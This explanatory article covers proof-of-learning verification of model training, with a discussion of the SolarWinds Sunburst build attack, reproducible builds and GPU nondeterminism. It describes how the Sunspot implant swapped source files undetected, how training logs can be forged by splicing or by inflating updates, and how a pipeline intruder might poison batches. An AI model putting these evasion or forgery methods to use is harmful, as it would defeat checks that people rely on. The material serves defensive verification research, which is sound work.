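# Proof-of-learning and segment recomputation: checking how a model was trained

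## What SolarWinds changed after Sunburst, and why a training run is harder to repeat

Proof-of-learning is a technique for checking how a developer says it trained a machine-learning model. The developer, or *trainer*, saves copies of the model at intervals during training and hands them over with the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds. A second party, the *verifier*, reruns only some of the stretches of training between saved copies and checks whether each one ends close enough to the copy that the trainer saved. The technique exists because someone who has only the finished model cannot easily tell what data went into it or whether anybody altered it during training.

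Software has had a version of this problem for much longer. Most users receive compiled programs, which people can barely read, and trust the vendor that these came from the readable source code. In 2020 an attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network monitoring tools, broke that trust. The company responded by building its software more than once and comparing the results, which is a natural starting point for protecting an AI training run from the same kind of attack.

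### A clean repository and a malicious product

In December 2020 SolarWinds learned that attackers had put a backdoor, now known as Sunburst, into its Orion platform. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, dates the injection from 20 February 2020 and says that the attackers removed their code from the company's systems in June 2020, six months before anyone noticed. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, reports up to 18,000 downloads of the affected versions and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. It also reports that they never modified the source code repository, and that all the tampering happened while the company's machines were building the software from source.

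A separate program, Sunspot, inserted the backdoor on the build server. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated, describes how it worked. Sunspot started whenever the server booted and checked every second whether MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's tool for building programs, was running. If it was, Sunspot read the tool's command line from memory to see whether it was building Orion. If so, Sunspot computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and continued only if the hash matched that of the version the attackers had prepared for. It then moved the original aside, put a backdoored copy in its place under the same name, waited for the build to finish and restored the original.

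The attackers designed much of Sunspot to avoid breaking the build, since a failure would have sent developers looking for the cause. They used the hash check for this, wrapped their code in instructions that switch off compiler warnings, and added a signal that let Sunspot finish any swap in progress before it quit.

SolarWinds then signed the result. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*, written days after the discovery, infers that the malicious code probably went in before the signing stage, so the infected file carried a valid SolarWinds signature. The backdoor stayed inactive until at least 12 to 14 days after the file's last write time, and it shut down on machines whose network names suggested a test lab or SolarWinds itself. In-house testing would therefore most likely have shown an ordinary copy of Orion. A reviewer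 reading the repository would have found nothing either, and a customer checking the signature would have confirmed that SolarWinds released the file, but not that the file came from the source.

### Building the same thing again

SolarWinds made its first repair quickly, with a check introduced in an Orion release on 25 January 2021. *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, the company's white paper from late 2021, describes how the check traced compiled files back to their source files and compared the source files' hashes with those in the repository. This addresses Sunspot's method directly, because the source file that Sunspot swapped in would have had the wrong hash.

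The longer repair was a new build system, and SolarWinds shipped the first products built with it in July 2021. The system creates an environment for each task and destroys it when the task ends. Sunspot had depended on a persistent server that ran a scheduled task at every boot, and the new system has no such server.

Its outputs are also supposed to be *bit-exact*, identical in every bit, so that anyone can compare two builds by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. The comparison only works if untampered builds agree in every bit, and by default they often don't. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, list the usual causes: timestamps that the compiler writes into the program,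 the folder in which the build took place, the order in which the disk returns files, and parallel tasks that finish in a different order each time. Engineers can remove these causes, though the work is tedious. By 2021 volunteers had made over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a large Linux distribution, build identically.

According to SolarWinds' white paper, Microsoft installer files, the form in which customers receive some of its products, cannot be built identically. The company therefore records the hashes of both the installer and the components inside it, and compares builds using the components. The white paper also described fully identical output for .NET, the Microsoft technology behind the Orion file that Sunspot had swapped, as something Microsoft was still working towards.

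SolarWinds compares builds from isolated environments. Developers use the standard environment every day, while the validation environment has no internet connection, takes its jobs over an internal message channel, and performs the same build. Each environment signs a record of every step it takes and sends it to a common database, which the company can query to check whether a given version of the source produced the same files in both. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, an information sheet from June 2023, adds that no single person has access to all the environments, that a build fails if the system cannot verify a signature, and that the company compares environments before it releases anything.

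SolarWinds' documents are inconsistent about how many builds take place, despite the usual phrase "three parallel builds". The May 2021 update describes building in three separate environments. In the white paper and the 2023 sheet, two environments build and the third runs security scans. The 2023 sheet also says the company compares the validation environment with the security one, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of them. All of this comes from SolarWinds, and its documents give no results from any outside test of the system. SolarWinds also oversold the "parallel build" process in a June 2022 press release that called it the first of its kind, since Debian's developers had been building packages twice, in deliberately different environments, before Sunburst became public.

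### What agreement between two builds can prove

If Sunspot had infected only one of two build environments, the clean one would have compiled the real InventoryManager.cs, the two hashes would have differed, and the release would have stopped. To get past this check, an attacker has to make the same change in both environments at once, even though they use separate credentials and their machines are deleted after each job. SolarWinds says it designed the system to require this, and the design seems to do so. The attacker could instead target part of the comparison system, such as the database of signed records.

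Comparing builds does not catch a change that enters before the environments diverge. If the source code is already poisoned, every environment builds the same poisoned program and all the hashes match. Something close to this happened with XZ, a compression tool used deep inside many Linux systems. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how a maintainer using the name Jia Tan worked a backdoor into it over three years, until its discovery in March 2024. Jia Tan had earned the right to publish releases, so no break-in was needed. According to *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), it helped that few people checked the release archives against the code in the public repository, which made the archives a convenient place for malicious data. Two builders who start from the same archive will get the same result, but one who starts from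 the repository might not, so building from separately obtained inputs can expose some of these changes. It does not help when the malicious code is in the repository itself, where SolarWinds relies on peer review and automated scanning.

The same goes for shared tools, since a compromised compiler installed in every environment produces the same malicious program in each. Ken Thompson argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that no amount of reading the source protects a user from what an untrusted tool does with it. Lamb and Zacchiroli take that lecture as their starting point.

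Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a scheme in which independent builders each publish the hash they obtained, and a user can reject a download whose hash differs from most of theirs. This requires public source code. SolarWinds does not publish Orion's source, so its comparison reassures the company itself, but customers learn only from SolarWinds that the builds matched.

### The parts of a training run

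A neural network is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Training usually begins with random weights and adjusts them in a long series of steps. At each step the computer takes a *batch*, a small portion of the training data, runs the model on it, and measures how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which changing it would raise the error, and moves each weight a little the other way. In the simplest form this *gradient step* is

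wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls how far the weights move.

In practice the update rule, or *optimizer*, also keeps information from past steps. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the *optimizer state*, and continuing a run exactly requires them as well as the weights. The run also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and a *random seed* fixes their sequence in advance. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one step, along with the optimizer state if replay needs it. A *segment* is the steps between two neighbouring logged checkpoints.

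A training run closely resembles a software build, with the data, code, settings and seed as the source and the final weights as the product. The weights are much harder to read than a compiled program, which an analyst can at least partly turn back into code, as researchers did with Sunburst. If the dataset is poisoned, repeating the run exactly reproduces the damage, just as rebuilding from a poisoned repository does.

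A training run, however, can be checked in pieces. Each step needs the result of the one before, so nobody can jump to step 500,000 from the beginning. But with the checkpoint from step 499,000, anyone with the data and enough hardware can redo the next thousand steps and compare the result with the trainer's log. Proof-of-learning relies on this property.

This check is only meaningful if the trainer cannot rewrite the log after learning which piece the verifier will inspect. To prevent that, the trainer publishes a *commitment* early, which is a hash of, for instance, the dataset or a checkpoint. The hash does not show the contents, but the verifier can detect any later change, because an altered version would have a different hash when the trainer reveals it. Small items such as a learning rate need an extra step, because an outsider could hash every plausible value until one matched.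 The trainer therefore mixes in a long random number before hashing and reveals that number later too.

A run may have thousands of checkpoints and billions of pieces of data, so publishing a separate hash for each would be clumsy. A *Merkle tree* reduces them to one hash. The trainer hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every item in the tree. To show that a checkpoint was in the tree, the trainer provides the checkpoint and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten neighbouring hashes, or 320 bytes if each hash is 256 bits long. The root doesn't show that the contents are good, because a trainer can also commit to a poisoned dataset.

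### The price of doing it three times

SolarWinds can afford to build everything again because building software is cheap, and its developers do it every day. Developers seldom publish the cost of a frontier training run, one that produces a model near the limit of current capability, so public estimates lag behind the newest models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. It reports that this kind of cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion for the largest runs by 2027. If GPT-4's figure grew at that rate from its release in 2023, a frontier run in 2026 would cost over $500 million, and three would cost more than $1.5 billion. This extrapolation from old data could easily be off by a factor of two. It also leaves out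 staff and failed experiments, though a repeat would need little of either.

Time is as much of an obstacle as money. Meta's July 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 reports that training the largest version, with 405 billion weights, took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Meta used up to 16,000 of these specialised processors, and with all of them running continuously, the training would take about 80 days. Three runs in parallel would have needed 48,000 processors for those 80 days, while three runs in sequence would have delayed the release by more than five months.

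The cost of a training run varies widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the final run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. A determined company could repeat a run of that size. For the largest runs, the cost looks prohibitive, and it keeps growing.

Repeating a training run might not settle the matter anyway. Large runs are often interrupted, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unplanned. Arithmetic on many processors can also give slightly different results each time, and a difference in the last digit of one weight is enough to change a checkpoint's hash completely. Two honest runs may therefore fail the test that SolarWinds applies to its builds. One benefit of the interruptions is that trainers already save checkpoints regularly to recover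 from them.

### Who is cheating, and what it costs them

The Sunburst attackers deceived SolarWinds as well as its customers, and SolarWinds had every reason to check that its builds were clean. Much of the research on proof-of-learning instead assumes that the party who did the training may be lying about it. The two cases are easy to confuse, but they call for different defences.

A *dishonest trainer* controls the hardware and the data and writes the log. It may want to save work, for instance by claiming to have trained a model that it stole, or by billing a client for computing it never did. It may also want to hide something, such as data it had no right to use or a longer run than it declared. A *forged log* is one that passes the check although the training it describes never took place. If forging a log takes as much work as training honestly, a trainer that wants to save work has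 little to gain from it. A trainer with something to hide may still be willing to do that work. In either case, the verifier has to be someone other than the trainer, because a comparison run on the trainer's own machines proves nothing to outsiders.

A *pipeline intruder* secretly alters an honest trainer's run. A training version of Sunspot might swap a few batches for poisoned ones while the log still recorded the clean ones, or edit the weights in memory between two checkpoints. A defence that only makes forgery take more work would hardly deter such an attacker. SolarWinds found that the Sunburst group had been inside its systems for at least nine months before the first trial injection in October 2019, and the group then waited months more before using the real backdoor.

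An intruder has a disadvantage that a dishonest trainer does not, because the trainer is working with the verifier against the intruder. The trainer can fix the true data and settings in advance and recompute segments on machines that the intruder has not reached. The intruder then has to make the altered weights look like the result of inputs it did not choose. The distinction is less clear for an insider with the right passwords, and SolarWinds, with more than 500 engineers, designed its system partly with insiders in mind.

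Full parallel builds work against an intruder because they check every step, but nobody can afford to do that for a frontier training run. To rely on spot checks instead, a verifier needs to know how much of the run to recompute, and how closely the results must match, to protect the run about as well as a second build protects software. The answer may be different when the trainer is the one cheating.

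## The proof-of-learning protocol, step by step

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that most later work either attacks or tries to repair. The idea comes from Bitcoin's proof-of-work. A miner has to find a number that gives a hash of a required form, which takes an enormous number of attempts, while anyone can check the answer in one. Training a neural network already takes a great deal of computation, so Jia and colleagues added no puzzle. They wanted ordinary training to leave a record that nobody could produce with less computation than the training itself.

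### Ownership disputes and outsourced training

Proof-of-learning has two intended uses. One is settling ownership disputes, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The developer and the thief hold the same final weights, so an arbitrator such as a court cannot tell from the weights who trained the model and asks both for a training log. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account of the scheme, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) compare owning a model to owning a car. You own a car because you spent money on it, and in their view a developer owns a model because it spent computation on training it.

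In outsourced training, a model's owner (the verifier) pays someone else (the trainer) to do some or all of the training and wants to know that they did it correctly. Wrong weights can come from a faulty processor as well as a dishonest trainer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* names Replicate, Together AI and Amazon SageMaker among the services that now train models for clients who lack the hardware, and those clients must largely trust the service.

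Neither use involves a pipeline intruder of the Sunburst kind. The adversary in both is the party that hands over the log, and the authors set their security requirement accordingly. Write C_T for the cost of honest training, C_V for the cost of checking the log, and C_A for the cost of forging one by any method. On average, they require

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T] and E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A].

Checking a proof must take no more computation than training the model, and forging one must take at least as much. *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* accepts a forgery that takes as much computation as the original training, which it calls an "honest spoof", because the thief has saved nothing by stealing the model. This standard works better against a thief who wants a free model than against a trainer who wants to hide how a model was trained.

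In this threat model, the forger knows the final weights, the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), the optimizer, the settings and the whole training dataset, which the forger may also alter. The forger does not know the owner's randomness, which includes the starting weights, the batch order, the seeds and the small irregularities of the owner's hardware.

### What the trainer records

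Training goes through the data many times, and each full pass is an *epoch*. With E epochs of S steps each, the run has T = E·S steps. The log has four parts:

- the weights, saved every k steps, where k is the *checkpoint interval* and therefore the length of a segment;
- the batch indices, which give the position in the dataset of every example used at each step;
- a hash of each batch (the authors call it a signature);
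- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate, together with the architecture, the optimizer and the formula that measures the model's error.

At the start of each epoch, the trainer shuffles the data into S batches. At each step, the trainer updates the weights by gradient descent and records the indices, the hash and the settings. Every k-th step, the trainer also saves the weights. Training itself does not change, which the authors consider a main advantage.

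If |W| is the size of one saved set of weights, the checkpoints take up

(E·S / k) · |W|.

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has as many pictures in a hundred classes. Both trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, roughly 1.1 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving it once per epoch takes about 216 megabytes, and saving it at every step takes 84 gigabytes. Storing each weight in two bytes halves these figures, but *Proof-of-Learning*, the code published with the paper, also saves the optimizer state with every checkpoint, which roughly doubles them for the optimizer used here.

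When training ends, the trainer encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs the result with its own private key. It then publishes the encrypted log, or just the signature, with a timestamp or on a public ledger. A thief who republishes the log will have a later date. The verifier and its key must already exist when training ends, so a court or registry would have to set them up before any dispute arose.

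The trainer can keep the dataset private at first by publishing only the hashes and revealing the examples when the verifier asks for them. The paper's term for this is lazy verification. The hashes commit the trainer to the data, so the trainer cannot construct a dataset afterwards to fit a false log. The published code is weaker here than the paper's protocol because it hashes the whole dataset once instead of hashing each batch. A verifier using the code needs all the data to check the hash, even to replay a single segment.

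The verifier replays the run with whatever settings the trainer declares and cannot confirm that they are correct. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a reply to critics by some of the original authors. They also insist that the verifier should choose the interval k, because replay errors build up over a long interval and force the verifier to be more lenient. The 2021 description leaves open who chooses k, listing it only as an input to the trainer's procedure.

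### Checking where the run began

After checking the signature and decrypting the log, the verifier looks at the starting weights. Developers who train from scratch draw these from a standard random distribution, for instance a bell curve whose width depends on the size of the layer. The trainer has to pick one from a public list. The verifier then applies the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which judges whether a set of numbers could plausibly have come from a given distribution. For each layer, the verifier sorts the weights and finds the largest gap between the observed and the expected share of weights below any value x:

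D = maxₓ | F_observed(x) − F_claimed(x) |.

The test uses D and the number of weights to compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the weights came from the claimed distribution. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value falls below 0.01.

The test prevents an easy fraud, in which a thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps, logs those steps truthfully and claims to have started from very lucky random weights. Jia and colleagues measured how many training steps it takes for a model's weights to fail the test. ResNet-20 failed after 7 steps on average and ResNet-50 after one, when their accuracy was 10.5% and 1.1%, barely above the 10% and 1% expected from guessing. The weights of a model good enough to steal would therefore fail the test immediately.

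An honest trainer can also fail this test. If a network has 20 layers and each has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, about 18% of honest starts will have at least one failure. The paper recommends correcting for multiple tests only when the layers' starting weights are not independent, but the problem arises even when they are. A stricter threshold would solve it with little loss of detection power, since the p-values of trained networks drop almost to zero within a few steps. Because the test sorts the weights, it can detect how many are large or small but not where they sit in the layer.

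Many developers *fine-tune* an existing model, which means they continue training it on new data, instead of starting from random weights. The trainer must then also supply a valid log for the starting model. If that model was itself fine-tuned, the verifier needs a log for the earlier model too, and so on back to a random start. The proof-of-learning paper calls this a chain of trust. The verifier can keep a list of logs that have already passed, so a popular base model needs only one check.

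A long chain can fail verification even when every log in it is honest. The probability that the whole chain passes is the product of the probabilities for its logs, so ten honest logs that each pass 95% of the time would all pass only about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation but could not say how serious it would be in practice, because nobody had yet built such a chain.

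### Replaying the largest updates

An *update* here is the change in the weights from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier computes the size of every update in the log, which takes only subtraction, and ranks them within each epoch. It then replays the Q largest updates of each epoch. For each one the verifier

1. obtains the data for that segment and checks it against the hashes;
2. loads the logged checkpoint W_t and performs the k training steps with the logged batches and settings, which gives a new set of weights W′_{t+k};
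3. compares this with the logged checkpoint W_{t+k}, and rejects the whole log if d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) > δ.

The distance d can be the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching weights. The tolerance δ allows for the small differences that hardware introduces into honest replays. It must be larger than the reproduction error of an honest segment and much smaller than d_ref, the reference distance between two models trained independently by the same recipe. Jia and colleagues set δ about a hundred times smaller than d_ref.

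The verifier starts with the largest updates for two reasons. Honest updates tend to be small, because a step that is too big overshoots and makes the model worse. A forger who skips most of the training has to cover the same distance in fewer steps, so at least one update ought to be unusually large. This rule works better against forgers than saboteurs. An intruder who swaps a clean batch for a poisoned one would probably cause an update of ordinary size, so the verifier would have no reason to replay it based on the ranking.

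The cost of replay is E·Q·k training steps out of E·S, so the verifier repeats a fraction

Q·k / S

of the run. With k = 10 and Q = 1, this is 10/390, or 2.6%. An epoch contains S/k segments, so the fraction is also Q divided by the number of segments per epoch, which means that cheap checking depends on frequent checkpoints. Jia and colleagues point out that a trainer who saves only once per epoch, as many do anyway, needs no extra storage and still gets reproduction errors well below d_ref. But there is then only one segment in each epoch, and replaying the largest one means repeating the entire run. At k = 10 the ResNet-20 log takes about 8 gigabytes for the weights alone, nearly 40 times as much as with one checkpoint per epoch. The defaults in the published code, k = 100 and Q = 2, would have the verifier repeat at least half of a run with 390 steps per epoch.

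The verifier also sees much more of the data than of the computation. The batches differ from epoch to epoch, so the examples it needs accumulate. The authors put the expected share of the dataset at

1 − (1 − Q·k / S)^E,

which for k = 10, Q = 1 and 200 epochs comes to more than 99%. For a private dataset, then, lazy verification mostly delays disclosure until somebody disputes the model. The authors suggest that the two sides could use multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing on data without revealing it, and they accept that this would add to the cost.

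### Why forging ought to be expensive

Replay can only show that the logged segments are consistent with the logged data and settings. The verifier can conclude that somebody did the training only if forgery takes at least as much work as training. The paper gives two arguments for this, and some parts of them are much better supported than others.

Their argument from noise begins with the gradient step, to which they add a term z_t for the irregularities of hardware and low-level software:

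w_{t+1} = w_t − η · g_t + z_t.

They assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step and follows the same distribution. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and under this assumption every step adds the same amount, H(z). Over T steps the total is

H(run) = T · H(z),

so the entropy grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the number of paths the run could take grows exponentially. If the noise added only one bit per step, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet runs would have 2^78,000 possible paths. A thief who retrains the model therefore has practically no chance of reproducing the owner's checkpoints, even with the same data and the same starting weights. The same result prevents the verifier from replaying a whole run in one go, which is why each replay starts from a logged checkpoint.

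Jia and colleagues prove this result, given the assumption about noise. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later called that assumption oversimplified in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which shares several authors with the original paper. Entropy measures unpredictability, not distance, so the theorem would hold even if all the possible paths stayed extremely close together. Jia and colleagues found by measurement that the paths drift far apart, but did not prove it. If trainers removed the noise altogether, H(z) would be zero and the theorem would offer no protection. Jia and colleagues would welcome the change, because the thief would still not know the seeds or the order of the batches, and the verifier could compare results much more strictly.

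Their other argument concerns running the training backwards. A thief starts with the final weights and could try to work out which weights came before them, then which came before those, back to a plausible start. For one step, this means finding the w_{t−1} that satisfies

w_{t−1} − η · g(w_{t−1}) = w_t.

This is hard because the thief must compute the gradient at the very weights they are looking for. No known formula solves this for deep networks, so the thief must guess the weights, compute the gradient there, and correct the guess. Each guess takes about as much computation as one training step, and one guess is rarely enough. In the paper's tests on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, going backwards took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training forwards.

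The proof-of-learning paper proves that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, under the same assumption about noise. The backward process has strictly more only if several earlier states could lead to the same weights. The researchers suspect this is true of deep networks but leave the question to later work. The important claim about computation is Conjecture 1, which states that inverting a run by numerical root-finding, the guess-and-correct method, always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. The researchers say they know of no way to prove it.

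A thief might hope to save work by taking fewer but larger steps backwards. The evidence on this is experimental. On LeNet-5, the errors rose quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. Another experiment took 50 backward steps on each ResNet and then replayed them forwards. The replay missed by 4.8% of d_ref for ResNet-20, against about 0.1% for honest single steps, and by 1.6% for ResNet-50. A tolerance of 1% of d_ref would reject both, the second only narrowly. If the verifier added up the absolute differences instead of using the Euclidean distance, the ResNet-50 figure would be 0.5% and would pass. However, the thief would still have done more computation than training requires, and would still need to arrive at believable starting weights. Going back 50 steps from a model trained for only 50 steps gave weights that clearly failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on both networks.

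Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only one method of forging, while the requirement E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A] covers all of them. Fang and colleagues later accepted that the 2021 paper did not formally analyze the protocol's security. They reduced the general question, whether someone with the final weights can find a valid path to them with less computation than training takes, to an open problem in the theory of deep learning. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that such schemes in general rest heavily on conjecture and experimental observation.

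### Splicing two unrelated runs

A thief can use a much simpler attack than inversion by joining two genuine training logs. The thief fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch, logging the path from the stolen weights to a slightly different model that works about as well. The thief then briefly trains a second network of the same architecture from a proper random start and puts that log before the first. The result looks like one run from random weights to a good model, and its only false update is the jump from the second network's weights to the stolen ones.

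Jia and colleagues built spliced logs for both ResNets, saving a checkpoint at every step. The jump at the splice was far larger than any genuine update and about as large as d_ref, as one would expect of two unrelated models. Ranking the updates by size therefore puts the splice at the top of its epoch, so checking one update per epoch (Q = 1) is enough to expose it. This takes 200 training steps in total. Checking 200 of the 78,000 updates at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice, and random checks would have to cover half the run to have an even chance. This is the most favourable case for ranking, since the forger made no effort to hide the jump.

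A forger could try to hide the jump to the stolen weights by adding a term to the training objective that gradually pulls the new network towards them. The verifier would reject this log, because the objective would include the final weights before the run had reached them. The forger also cannot easily get the same effect by altering the training data, because the added term does not depend on the data and so gives no gradient for adjusting it. In tests, search methods that need no gradient took far more computation than the training itself.

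A forger can also hide a false update by making other updates bigger, and the paper that introduced the check acknowledges that this defeats it. A forger who knows Q can take Q genuine updates in every epoch with an enormous learning rate. These fill the top of the ranking, so the verifier replays them and never checks the false update below. They pass because the verifier uses the learning rate declared in the log. This takes Q·k training steps per epoch, the same number the verifier replays, so reducing the work of verification also reduces the work of forgery. At k = 10 and Q = 1, the forger would need about 2.6% of the computation of full training.

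The paper suggests using a large Q, adding some randomly chosen updates, or testing the model's accuracy at intervals, since enormous steps would probably ruin it. A larger Q increases the forger's work only in proportion to the verifier's. It could deter more if the forger did not know its value, but the paper also suggests that the law might fix Q, in which case forgers could look it up. Random checks avoid this weakness if the trainer cannot predict them, though one random check has only a 1 in 390 chance of finding a single splice.

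## Why a replayed segment does not match exactly, and how large a difference to accept

Whether the verifier ranks the updates or picks them at random, it then replays a segment and compares the resulting weights with those in the log. By default, honest replays don't always agree in every bit, because computers round the results of arithmetic and GPUs don't always do the arithmetic in the same order. If honest replays always agreed exactly, the verifier could compare hashes, as SolarWinds does with its builds, and the tolerance δ would be zero.

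### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Training hardware keeps more digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format and about three in the 16-bit ones, but it has the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In that order the 32-bit result is 23.3828144, but adding the 0.2 before the 13.16 gives 23.3828125. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the 16-bit format can represent, so rounding to 16 bits turns these results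 into 23.391 and 23.375, which differ in the fourth digit rather than the eighth.

A GPU multiplies matrices by adding up long lists of products, splitting the work among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same multiplication differently on each model and combines the partial sums in a different order. Even on one chip, the order in which threads finish can change because the time a thread waits for data depends on where the data sits in memory. GPU libraries also offer several programs, called *kernels*, for the same operation, and each may add in a different order.

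Large runs add another source of variation. Each GPU computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the GPUs then add these gradients together over the network. In one common arrangement, each GPU adds its gradient to a running total and passes the total to the next GPU, so the result can depend on the route the network software chooses.

Fixing the random seed does not help with any of this, and it may not even produce the same random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch, a widely used training library, the same seed on five types of GPU. The random numbers matched only when they requested at most 40,960 at a time. At 40,961, an older GPU, the T40, produced different numbers from the rest, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti did too.

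### Reproduction error, reference distance and tolerance

The *reproduction error* of a segment is the distance between the checkpoint in the log and the one the verifier gets by replaying:

ε(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}).

A raw distance is hard to interpret on its own, so Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, d_ref, between two models trained from different starting weights and with different batch orders. A normalized error of 1 therefore means that the replayed weights are as far from the logged weights as an unrelated model's would be. The tolerance δ for this error has to lie above the largest honest error and far below 1.

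In their 2021 experiments, Jia and colleagues replayed ResNet-20's training one step at a time and got a normalized error of about 0.001. When they replayed all 78,000 steps without a break, the error was 0.955, even though they used the same starting weights, batch order and settings. They then turned on PyTorch's deterministic operations, which restrict the library to algorithms that should give repeatable results. This reduced the full-replay error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On ResNet-50 it did not reduce the error, probably because the main source of randomness was outside the operations that PyTorch controlled.

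These numbers depend on when and how they were measured. By 2024 Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run identically on the same type of GPU, using a fixed seed and the library's deterministic settings. The result still changed when they switched to another type of GPU, but the final weights were only 1.1 apart, less than 1% of the 133.2 between models trained on differently ordered data. In the 2021 replay, the drift was almost as large as d_ref. The two groups used different models and settings, so a tolerance that suits one run can be far too loose or too strict for another.

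Jia and colleagues say that the verifier must calibrate the tolerance δ in advance for the hardware, architecture, dataset, segment length and settings. As a rule of thumb, they set it to the average size of a few gradient updates. This seems too generous for very short segments. If δ is about as large as one genuine update and each segment is one step long, many segments would pass even if the trainer had left the weights unchanged. In longer segments the weights change more, but replay error also accumulates, so δ must be larger, and some forgeries rely on that larger tolerance.

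### Making training bit-exact

The most direct remedy is to make every operation add in a fixed order, so that the tolerance can be zero. Recent measurements suggest that this slows training much less than it did in 2021, at least for some kinds of run. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that bit-exact training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs reduced overall speed by 1.6% to 8.2%. They used deterministic versions of each kernel and of the network additions because they needed bit-exact training for a scheme that proves facts about a run without revealing the model.

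Most of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from the backward pass of *attention*, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The deterministic version runs 23% to 82% slower than the ordinary one, and the gap grows with the length of the text. A newer method, DASH, runs 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic version. Reducing the slowdown to below 5% on long texts is considered an open problem.

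For a frontier run costing $100 million, the 1.6% to 8.2% would come to $1.6 million to $8.2 million. That is far less than the cost of a second run, and spending it makes any later replay much easier to judge. But the estimate extrapolates from eight GPUs to thousands, and larger runs use arrangements that the test did not include.

*Tensor parallelism* splits a single matrix multiplication across several GPUs. The GPUs must then add their partial results within every layer, as well as combine gradients at the end of a step. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fast method for these additions stops being deterministic once the data exceeds 128 megabytes, and the deterministic settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth, so transfers would take roughly three to nine times as long. They propose a special kernel that uses the fixed connections between the GPUs, but they have not yet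 shown that it works at full speed.

*Mixture-of-experts* models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts and sends each piece of text to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which expert handles the text, so the replay performs a different computation. Bit-exact execution prevents this, but the trainer must also declare a rule for breaking exact ties and log or commit to the routing decisions. Reproducing these decisions is harder because the pattern of traffic between GPUs depends on the routing and so changes with the data.

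Reinforcement learning creates training data during training. The model generates answers, receives a score for each, and learns from the scored answers. It writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing at random among likely continuations, so one different choice can alter everything after it. To replay such a segment, the verifier needs the sampling seeds and settings and the scoring rule, and must exactly reproduce both the model's output and its training. If the trainer instead logged the answers and the verifier treated them as data, the verifier could check that the update followed from those answers, but not that the model had produced them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks where a fixed rule assigns the score, such as running tests on generated code, because a learned scoring model would need its own verified training history.

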